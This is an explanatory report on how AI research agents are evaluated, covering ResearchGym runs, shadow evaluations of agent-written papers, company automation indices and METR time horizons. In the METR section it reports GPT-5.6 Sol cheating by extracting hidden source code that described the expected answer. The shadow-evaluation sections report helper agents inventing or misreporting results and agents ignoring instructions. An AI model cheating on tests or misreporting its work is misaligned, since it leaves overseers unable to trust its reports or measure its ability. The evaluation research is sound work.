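The main agent used GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It made three runs on each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It could search the web, but the researchers blocked 160 addresses connected with the papers. The table shows one measure per task.

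| Task | Average of three runs | Best run | Baseline | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn new classes without forgetting old ones (accuracy, %) | 30.8 | 80.4 | 86.8 | 88.0 |
| Split materials-science terms into units for a language model (F1 score, %) | 14.1 | 42.3 | 83.5 | 84.9 |
| Match images to text when the queries have changed (% correct) | 37.4 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Explain a prediction about a time series (higher is better) | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
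| Train a simulated robot from stored experience (reward) | 580 | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

Only one of the 15 runs beat the baseline. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, most of which repeat an experiment on another dataset. The agent completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. A run without a valid result counts as zero, which explains some of the low averages. On the materials task, only one of the three runs produced a result.

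The successful run was on the time-series task, where Garikaparthi and colleagues report that the agent surpassed the published method. It did so on the measure in the table and on the task's overall score. But on the task's second measure, the same run scored 0.525, below both the baseline (0.573) and the published method (0.602).

Garikaparthi and colleagues also express results as a fraction of the published score, which can make a poor result look good. The best run on learning new classes reached 91% of the published accuracy, but the baseline the agent started with was already at 99%.

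To find out whether the agent lacked good ideas or failed to carry them out, the researchers ran it once more on each task and told it the main idea of the withheld method. It still didn't beat any of the baselines. On the robot task, the idea was to train a second model that generates artificial experience. The agent described this correctly in its plan, but its generator never produced anything, and the robot earned a reward of 71. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that poor execution held the agent back more than a lack of ideas did. But one run per task is weak evidence, and on the materials task, the run with the hint did much better than any run without it.

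The agent's own ideas were also narrow. In more than 20 runs on learning new classes, it always proposed adding small trainable parts to the model and discouraging changes to the weights that matter most for earlier classes, though it gave this method different names. On the materials task, the human authors had collected thousands of documents and trained a model on them, but the agent always wrote text-matching rules.

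Agents also misjudged whether their experiments were working. In one run, a training job crashed and its log stopped growing at 12:57. Claude Code, with Opus 4.5, looked at the unchanged log six times between 20:46 and 22:13 and decided the output was probably delayed. In another run, the GPT-5 agent started three jobs in parallel, took their empty logs as a sign of failure and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. Even when the researchers gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the agent spent much of the extra time on retries and did no better.

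GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so current agents may do considerably better on these tasks.

### Two unpublished papers

In ResearchGym, the agent can at least measure whether its method beats the baseline. Some developers have evaluated research that lacks such a measure by submitting AI-written papers to conferences for peer review. One of three papers by The AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold of a 2025 workshop. Kirgis and colleagues consider peer review too erratic for this purpose. Two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

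Shadow evaluations use judges who know the subject better, because they have spent months on the same questions for their own unpublished papers. They grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Because the judges' papers are unpublished, the agent can't find the answer online, and no model can have learned it in training.

David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute asked the first question, which was whether researchers can break down a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The agent had to find a way to do this, show whether the traits were independent, and test whether they affected a behaviour it hadn't trained.

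The second question, from Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. When new data differ from its examples, the model can become less accurate without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has dropped but ignores harmless changes in the data, without access to the correct answers for the new data. The alarm also had to use something particular to models like TabPFN.

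Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in OpenClaw, a scaffold that can run models from different companies. Each run had $3,000 for model use, GPU credits and full web access. The time limit was five days, which the researchers later extended to six. The agent could start helper agents and check its remaining time and money at any time. A separate reviewing agent criticised each draft, seeing only the paper itself and a NeurIPS review form. The agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing services.

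Agents in pilot runs had settled on an approach too early, so the new instructions called for 48 hours of exploration before any writing. Agents could start writing sooner if a helper agent judged that they had explored enough.

### Planned time and actual time

For the personality question, the agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It tried the first, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours without pursuing the other two. It had hoped to show that training a trait would also change untrained behaviour. An early test found no such effect, so the agent dropped that claim and used more computing power to confirm the negative result on larger models.

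The agent's draft scored 3 out of 10 in its first review. The agent then ran the experiments the reviewer had demanded. One of them, a comparison with a rival method on an equal training budget, overturned the paper's main claim. When the agent declared the paper finished, its own reviewer still recommended rejection. The researchers gave the agent another day, and it spent nine hours on three graphics processors testing a new method, which failed. This was the closest either agent came to starting again, and it happened only after the original deadline.

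For the TabPFN question, the agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It never returned to the search. Instead, it argued that no alarm of the required kind could work better than existing ones. It went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "weak reject". A test on a second model seemed to reverse its conclusion, but the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. It finished with three and a half hours left, received the extra day, and submitted its last version two hours before the new deadline.

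| | Personality question | TabPFN question |
|---|---|---|
| Early commitment | Explored for 5 hours instead of about 42 | Settled on its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned |
| Share of the $3,000 spent | Just over a third | About 40% |
| Memory resets caused by a software bug | 5 | 14 |
| References (in the authors' own paper) | 16 (52) | 36 (69) |
| Quality, clarity, significance, originality (each out of 4) | 2, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 2, 2 |
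| Overall grade (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

Africa criticised the choice of five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), which seemed arbitrary, and noted that the results didn't extend to a set of ten. The main measurement was also partly circular, because the agent trained the model on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait. But he found it interesting that a model could take on the style of misbehaving models without giving harmful answers.

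Nguyen objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside TabPFN and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal could work. The agent also proposed a simpler alarm that ignores the model's internals, which Nguyen thought largely repeated earlier work. The alarm's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a harmful change above a harmless one, was 0.76 on artificial data but only 0.60 on real data. Guessing would give 0.50.

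### Five kinds of failure

Kirgis and colleagues identify five problems in the logs. The agents judged poorly what makes a result publishable, showed little creativity once a plan had failed, did not really backtrack, had poor awareness of resources, and increasingly neglected instructions.

The agents showed poor judgement mainly in their tests, rejecting promising ideas after trying them on small, hand-made or artificial datasets. If a new method truly raises accuracy from 70% to 75%, and an agent tests the old and new methods on 100 examples each, the difference will be statistically significant only about 12% of the time. A failed test is therefore almost no reason to drop the method. Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, so each premature rejection left them with a weaker one.

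The lack of creativity appeared later. Both papers describe the agents' initial ideas as reasonable and similar to the researchers' own early attempts. But when reviews pointed out basic flaws, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of designing a better experiment. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

The agents backtracked on details, and they reran experiments when a review raised doubts, but they didn't reconsider their choice of approach. The scaffold let them start a helper with no memory of the failed attempts, yet they rarely used helpers to rethink the approach, though they used them constantly for other work. They also left more than half of their model budgets unused, and one declared its project complete seven hours before a deadline, just after its reviewer had rejected the work again.

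The agents acknowledged the rules about exploration early on but later ignored them. Only one of the two agents used its single paid credit for the strongest outside reviewing service. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

These categories overlap. Dropping an idea after a weak test is poor judgement, and never returning to it is a failure to backtrack, so one decision can count as both. The study's coauthors also disagree about the cause. Some attribute it to a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into an early belief. The five categories are therefore more useful for describing what the agents did than for explaining it.

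The agents' AI reviewers performed better than the agents. In 15 rounds of self-review, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they named many of the faults that the human graders later raised. But they listed serious faults next to trivial ones, and the agents treated both as equally important. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside review service, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

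Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could help train better research agents. They point out that their data can't show whether these reviewers are reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right every time. Mixing the agents' drafts with strong human papers would show whether the reviewers can tell them apart.

### What the agents did well

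The engineering largely succeeded. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments, collected reviews by email and produced complete papers. They overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in OpenClaw, which the researchers fixed. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. The same team had used a similar set-up with Opus 4.6 to build and release an iPhone app.

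The agents were also fairly honest. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case.

More reasoning improved the papers. In the pilot runs, Opus 4.8 worked on the same questions with its reasoning mode off. It skimmed the literature and finished within a few days, and the researchers thought the results were too poor to send to the graders.

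### A second model and scaffold

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, giving it the same time and money. If Sol stopped early, the scaffold had another copy of Sol review the paper, then gave the agent the review and had it continue working.

Sol, by contrast, spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses before it began larger tests of one candidate. The few hundred dollars left for writing paid for a couple of drafts. The paper had badly formatted figures, no appendices and, in the researchers' view, no new contribution.

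Sol did make one clear improvement by finding and using a real dataset that had changed over time or between groups, whereas the Opus agents had worked almost entirely with artificial changes. It also registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly.

This repeat makes it unlikely that a defect in OpenClaw caused the failures. But the researchers relied on their own reading of the run to conclude that Sol failed in similar ways, whereas the original authors graded the two Opus papers.

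### Objections to the shadow evaluations

Two questions are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues chose them to represent demanding empirical research, and agents may do better on questions that call for a modest extension of earlier work. The researchers reply that the same failures appeared in all five runs, including the two pilots and the repeat with Sol. However, all five runs used the same two questions, so they show that the failures are repeatable but don't show that they are common in AI research.

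The study also has no human comparison. The original researchers had months and far more computing power, and no researcher new to the subject attempted either question in six days. Kirgis and colleagues respond that the agents left resources unused and that the graders objected to the choice of experiments, not their number. This response is convincing for the Opus runs but less so for Sol, which ran out of money.

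The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa wrote that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, in a side comment he said he wouldn't put in a real review. A grader's preference for his own approach could lower a grade. But the most serious criticism of the TabPFN paper, that a few failed signals don't prove that every signal fails, doesn't depend on preference. The agent's own reviewer, which saw only the paper, made the same point. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews and invite other experts to judge the work, though they are holding back one agent's paper and detailed logs while the original is unpublished.

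The memory resets are harder to dismiss. A conflict between OpenClaw and Anthropic's models repeatedly crashed the agent's session, and the researchers' fix was to restart it with its files and a short summary. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the resets made little difference because the two runs had 14 and five resets but produced similarly poor papers. But each run had a different question, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the resets from the difficulty of the question, and the run with more resets got the lower grade. Lost memory could also explain some of the forgotten instructions. Sol's failure in a different scaffold is better evidence that the resets made little difference.

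The TabPFN agent may have written up a negative result only because the agents had to produce a paper. Kirgis and colleagues accept this but think a human researcher would have resumed the search while time remained. They could test the effect of the requirement by allowing an agent to report that it found nothing worth publishing. If that agent still stopped searching after 14 hours, the requirement wouldn't be the reason.

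The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves in a runaway process, and that core member Stephan Rabanser co-wrote the original TabPFN paper and helped review the agents' work. Before the runs, the team asked 12 collaborators for predictions, and their median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%. The team's views probably influenced its choice of questions and interpretation of the logs more than the grades, because most reviewers would give a low grade to a paper that is over the page limit and has an unsupported main claim.

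Kirgis and colleagues plan further runs on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They used Fable 5 to revise the scaffold for this study but couldn't test the model as the research agent because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in frontier AI research. The results therefore provide little evidence about what the strongest current models could do.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure their own research

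AI companies can observe far more real research than any outside group, but they define and rate most of the published measures themselves. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Neither shadow evaluation would fit that definition, because the agent had to define most of the task itself and had little human direction.

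OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a small correction or a rescue, so this figure doesn't show how often the agents would have succeeded alone.

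The success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is reasonable when measuring success, but it probably removes much of the open-ended work, where an expert can take days to decide whether a result is good. The rates are therefore likely to overrepresent tasks with a clear test, such as making a broken training script run.

OpenAI's agents still do little of the planning. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text they produce, although an important decision may take only a sentence. OpenAI says that people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The shadow evaluations' budgets of $500 a day weren't unusually small, since the median OpenAI researcher uses more than $600 of model time a day at public prices. But OpenAI's agents have a researcher at hand to redirect them.

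Anthropic measures Claude's role in its AI research and development on a six-level scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, and none is at AL5.

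The scale comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. Anthropic applied it to its Slack messages and other internal records. According to the company's post, its own models made the ratings. Epoch AI has also divided AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, a list it calls a first attempt. OpenAI used these categories to sort its agents' work.

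This scale measures who did the work, not its quality or originality. The Opus runs in the shadow evaluations would arguably count as AL4, since the agent did nearly everything from a general instruction, but both papers were clear rejections. Claude could therefore lead a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks and still be bad at choosing what to investigate.

The percentage also depends on how the work is counted. Suppose Claude leads 26 tasks that would each take a person one hour, and people lead 74 tasks that each take eight hours. Claude then leads 26% of the tasks but only about 4% of the work measured in human hours.

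Language models may also be too lenient as judges. Kirgis and colleagues point out that Anthropic's June post *When AI builds itself* relied partly on Claude's rising success rate in "open-ended" coding sessions, as judged by a language model. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the human experts rejected outright. If models are similarly lenient with other open-ended work, such success rates are too high, though the trend could still be right if the judge's standards stay the same.

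Internal records are probably better evidence than staff opinion. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the small sample and the wording of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The new index doesn't ask staff for their impressions, but outsiders still can't check the ratings.

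That may change, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to its employees'. The evaluators could draw a random sample of the tasks that Claude supposedly led, rate the level of automation themselves, and ask researchers who know the subject whether the results were worth having.

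## What would show that an agent plans ahead?

An agent may do well on a long task without planning ahead. Whether its score is evidence of planning is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. AutoLab's verifier is a valid test of whether a program became faster, but it doesn't show why the agent took the steps it did, so a claim about planning needs other evidence.

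### Five explanations for the same result

The agent in the earlier example rearranges the attention program's data before adding instructions that process eight numbers at once. If its final program is far faster than the human reference, there are at least five possible explanations.

| Explanation | How it would produce the fast program | Observation that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | The agent rearranged the data because it expected the later instructions to need it | The agent skips the rearrangement when the processor lacks those instructions or there is too little time to add them |
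| Greedy search | Every change the agent kept made the program faster at once | The agent gets stuck when every useful route starts by making the program slower |
| Recall of a known method | The agent knew this optimisation from its training and wrote it out | The agent opens the same way after researchers alter the task so that the familiar method no longer pays |
| Repeated sampling | The agent tried many designs and one happened to work | The same number of fresh attempts, without memory, produces an equally good best result |
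| A plan from the scaffold | The software told the agent to restructure the program before tuning it | The same model stops doing this without the instruction, and other models start doing it with the instruction |

Several of these can be true of one run. The record can also be misleading. A temporary slowdown from the rearrangement seems to rule out greedy search only if the agent measured the program while it was slower. If the agent made both changes in a single edit, it would have measured only the faster program, and a greedy rule would have kept the edit.

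Recall is the hardest explanation to separate from foresight. An agent that has read many guides to fast attention code may know that the rearrangement comes first without working out why, in which case the foresight came from the people who wrote the guides. The difference matters for forecasts about AI research, because a new problem has no guide. It may not matter to someone who only wants a fast program, and human engineers also rely on learned methods.

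Earlier experiments address some explanations other than planning. EdgeBench's restarts are evidence that repeated sampling doesn't fully explain Claude Opus 4.8's scores, and AutoLab's scaffold comparisons show how much a prompt can add. Neither experiment changed how much an early step would be worth later, which is the change most likely to show whether an agent plans ahead.

### What METR's time horizon measures

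The best-known measure of ability on long tasks is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task, takes the geometric mean of their successful times, and runs agents on the same tasks, normally six times each. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the curve that METR originally fitted to each agent's results:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

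Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which p is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which p is 80%.

In 2025, METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (tdo, 2025), gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. The odds of success therefore fell from 4 to 1 on a 25-minute task to even on a 137-minute task. If the odds keep falling at this rate, each doubling of task length multiplies them by about 0.57, and GPT-5 would complete about 36% of tasks that take people four and a half hours.

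METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR hires know little about the project beforehand, and somebody who already works on the code would often need less time. METR's two-hour tasks are therefore closer to what a new employee could do in two hours.

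The latest horizon estimates are very uncertain. METR counts only 31 of the current suite's 228 tasks as taking people eight hours or more. Nguyen and Fithian report that the human time for 29% of the tasks is an expert's estimate, because METR had no valid measurements. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that such estimates are more common among the long tasks. Cotra reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

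Cheating makes the problem worse. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated the detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
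| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. Counting cheating as failure could underestimate an agent's ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly.

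*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is METR's next update. It includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Press accounts put the time horizon of the recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a human working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, citing The Information.

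Equal ratios on this scale also don't represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI models by fitting a flexible curve. They found that human time predicts a task's difficulty for AI well overall, but that difficulty hardly changes across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

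Agents do much worse on the work that AI companies actually give them. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, between 30 and 40 times shorter than METR's results would suggest. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. In November, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, as the Russian site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This trend is uncertain because staff may have changed what they ask for as the models improved. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write code for serving models.

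Nguyen and Fithian treat the time horizon's construct validity as a question of whether the time humans take on a task tracks its difficulty. The time horizon is evidence of planning only if difficulty also tracks the need for foresight, and a task can be difficult for many other reasons.

### Long tasks without long plans

METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they repeat something short. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have tried. Such debugging depends on memory and sensible reactions, and only a little on foresight, because nobody can plan for a bug that hasn't appeared yet.

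Even this requirement may be harder to meet as tasks get longer. Cotra observes that a typical one-hour task is almost impossible to divide, and doubts that the time horizon will still make sense for projects of several weeks. If a manager can split such a project into hundreds of short jobs, an agent that does each job well may complete the project by following the manager's plan rather than its own.

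An agent's horizon can also lengthen because it becomes more reliable, even if it plans no better. If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time and any error ends the attempt, the chance of finishing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%. The task length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. An agent could get the same improvement by catching and repairing nine out of ten of its errors. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to reliability and the ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

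The philosopher Toby Ord turns this idea into a simple model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time, its success rate falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

The half-life h is the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon should always be about 32% of h, because 0.5 to the power of 0.32 is 0.8. This works well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's 50% and 80% horizons for it as about 55 and 20 minutes, and the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 18 minutes. For GPT-5, the half-life model predicts 44 minutes, but METR's curve gave 25. The table compares the half-life model with METR's curve for GPT-5 at other task lengths.

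| Length of task for a person | METR's curve | Constant half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 36% | 25% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 24% | 6% |

GPT-5 failed more short tasks and completed more long ones than the constant risk in Ord's model would imply. METR's breakdown of GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours is more direct evidence against the model. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. Many of GPT-5's failures therefore came from something about the particular task, such as a skill it lacked or a mistake it always made. Ord's model may still describe the average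 over many tasks, but random slips can't be the only reason agents fail on long tasks.

Sinha and colleagues (2025) separate execution from planning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They give the model both the plan and the knowledge it needs, so any failure must be in carrying out the steps. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments of this kind in which earlier errors raised the error rate at later steps, at least in models that answer without reasoning first. Qwen3 was still fairly accurate at turn 100 when its reasoning mode was on. Steadily worsening work can therefore look like a planning failure even when the researchers supplied a correct plan.

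### Two direct studies of planning

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, tested foresight in a simplified setting. The agent answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each move follows one link. The researchers gave it a piece of the graph that was certain to contain a correct path, and every move had a known result. If the question is where a film's director went to university, for example, a link labeled "filmed in" looks relevant because the question is about a place, but only "directed by" leads to the answer.

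The researchers compared three ways of choosing the next link, usually with Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024. Single-step choice takes the link that scores best at that step. Beam search keeps several of the most promising partial paths. Lookahead follows each link a little further and judges it by where it leads. As the questions required longer paths, accuracy fell sharply with single-step choice. Beam search helped only a little, while accuracy fell more slowly with lookahead.

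The most useful part of the study is an experiment on the first move. Some links were traps, which scored well immediately but led away from the answer, and agents using single-step choice or beam search often took them. Wang and colleagues then forced the first move. Single-step choice, beam search and lookahead performed equally well after a correct first move, and all three failed after a trap. This is good evidence that the bad first choice caused the later failure, since the experiment changed only that choice. Lookahead could often recover from other early errors, so the traps were apparently worse than ordinary mistakes.

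Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing by immediate scores can be arbitrarily bad. If a rule ranks one action above another, some world exists where the higher-ranked action earns nothing and the other leads to a reward of any size. Widening the beam doesn't solve this, because in some worlds the beam still drops the best path at the first move. In some of these worlds, looking one move ahead is enough to find the best path. The proofs concern the worst case, so they don't show how often such cases occur in real tasks.

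Wang and colleagues built a system called FLARE from these ideas. It simulates several moves ahead, uses the outcomes to judge the next move, makes only that move and then plans again. With FLARE, the small Llama model often did better than the much larger GPT-4o did with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But FLARE's software performs the search, so this result shows that planning is useful but doesn't show that a language model plans by itself.

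The word "reasoning" in the title is also too broad. Wang and colleagues define a reasoning-based agent as one that always takes the action with the best immediate score, which rules out lookahead by definition. A current model can write several pages about the consequences of an action before taking it. Some of that text may amount to lookahead, which this experiment doesn't test.

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this one. It compares agents that choose one tool call at a time with agents that write a full plan first and replan only when a call fails. One example question is whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. A full plan is to look up Google, look up Instagram, find Instagram's parent company and compare the two companies. The longest chain of dependent steps, which Otani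 and colleagues call the depth, is three.

Otani and colleagues ran four models on about 3,000 questions of different depths and numbers of parallel branches. They also varied how well the tools handled inexact requests, such as asking for "employees" when the database says "employee_counts". They found no statistical evidence under any of these conditions that step-by-step planning was more accurate than making a full plan first, although it used more tokens. They suggest that full plans did badly in some earlier studies because those agents had no way to replan.

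The studies conflict less than they appear to. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, single-step choice ranks links by how good they look immediately, whereas Otani and colleagues' step-by-step agent sees the whole question each time and can work out later steps before choosing the next one. It may therefore form a complete plan at the start, even though it writes down only the next call.

Neither result transfers easily to research engineering. Following a link in a graph takes almost no time, so software can try thousands of paths. An agent on PostTrainBench can't know what a ten-hour training job will produce without running it, although small trials and past results can help it estimate. Otani and colleagues' rule for replanning is also too simple for this work. A failed database call is easy to detect because it returns nothing, but a bad training method usually runs without errors and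 produces a slightly disappointing model. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined data tasks and expect that choosing one step at a time may still be better for exploration.

However, Wang and colleagues' forced first move would transfer well. Researchers could start several PostTrainBench runs from each of two opening decisions, such as collecting better data or training immediately on the available data. If the final scores differed greatly between the two, researchers could then check how often agents choose the better opening without help. If the scores were about the same, that task would reveal little about planning.

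### A test with two routes

A task can reveal foresight when the best first action depends on how much time is left. In a hypothetical example, an agent can improve a program in two ways. Route A is a series of small repairs that gain 5 points an hour from the start. Route B is a redesign that gains nothing for three hours and then 12 points an hour.

| Hours | Points from route A | Points from route B |
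|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 12 |
| 5 | 25 | 24 |
| 6 | 30 | 36 |
| 8 | 40 | 60 |

The two routes score the same after about five hours and nine minutes. An agent with eight hours should choose B, which scores 60 points to A's 40, and an agent with four hours should choose A, which scores 20 to B's 12. Doing some repairs first doesn't help in the eight-hour run, because each hour of delaying the redesign gains 5 points from repairs and loses 12 from the redesign.

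An agent that plans should therefore start differently under the two budgets. Greedy search always chooses A, because B gains nothing at first. An agent that recalls a favourite method uses it under both budgets, and an agent that picks routes at random chooses B about equally often under both. If the scaffold tells the agent to redesign first, the agent will do so under both. A scaffold could include a rule about the budget, so researchers should use a scaffold that doesn't mention the choice.

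A simple habit could still look like foresight, because the agent may have learned that long projects call for big redesigns and short ones for quick repairs. To check this, researchers can lengthen the preparation for B to six hours and keep the eight-hour budget. B then earns only 24 points, so an agent that weighs the consequences should switch to A, while one that follows the habit will still choose B.

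The agent also needs some information about the two routes. If the instructions state the hourly gains, the test is mostly arithmetic, which current models do easily. A more realistic version might include notes from an engineer who tried a similar redesign, or let the agent run small trials. Researchers could use both versions, and if an agent chooses correctly only when given the hourly gains, it can compare the routes but has trouble estimating the gains itself.

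Since the test depends on the first actions, researchers could stop each run after an hour, which would make it affordable to repeat. Three runs per budget, the usual number in these benchmarks, would be too few. Even if all three long runs chose B and all three short runs chose A, a split this clean in either direction would occur by chance 10% of the time when three of the six runs choose B regardless of budget. With ten runs per budget, a split of eight choices of B under one budget and two under the other would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The scaffold should display the remaining time, because some agents respond weakly to a time limit for reasons unrelated to foresight.

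The full run would still be useful for checking whether B leads to a better result, but researchers should score it by the final result, because an average over the eight hours, as in AutoResearchExam, would put A ahead by 20 to 18.75.

### Changing the budget, the goal or the plan

Researchers can also interrupt the run to see whether the agent revises its choice sensibly. Suppose an agent with an eight-hour budget has started route B when it learns that it will have only four hours in total. If it learns this after one hour, with three left, staying with B would earn 12 points and switching to A would earn 15, so it should switch. If it learns this after two hours, staying would still earn 12 but switching would earn only 10, so it should stay. Testing both cases exposes agents that always change course after bad news as well as agents that never do.

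Researchers should count the needless changes an agent makes as well as the useful ones. Otherwise, a prompt that merely leads the agent to change things more often could appear to improve its planning. *The Ineliminable Anchor* makes a similar recommendation for tests of self-correction, because asking a model to reconsider can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

Changing the goal tests whether the agent understands what its earlier steps were for. Halfway through the attention task, for example, the researchers could tell the agent to minimize the program's memory use while keeping its speed above a set minimum. Some of the earlier work would still be useful, and some would have to be discarded. An agent that keeps optimizing for speed has either failed to revise its plan or lost the new instruction. For comparison, a fresh agent should start with the same half-finished program and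 the new goal. If the fresh agent does well and the interrupted one does badly, the old plan probably hindered the interrupted agent.

Many agents now write a plan at the start whether or not they use it, so written plans need a separate test. Chen and colleagues warn that training and evaluation signals may share the same assumptions about what progress looks like. If training rewards tidy task lists, agents will do well on an evaluation that credits such lists, whether or not they plan ahead.

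To test whether a plan has any effect, researchers could save a run at its midpoint and continue it several times each with the original plan, with no plan, and with a different but plausible plan. Every continuation should keep the program and the experiment log. If the researchers remove or replace the original plan, they must also delete it from the conversation, or the agent can still read it there.

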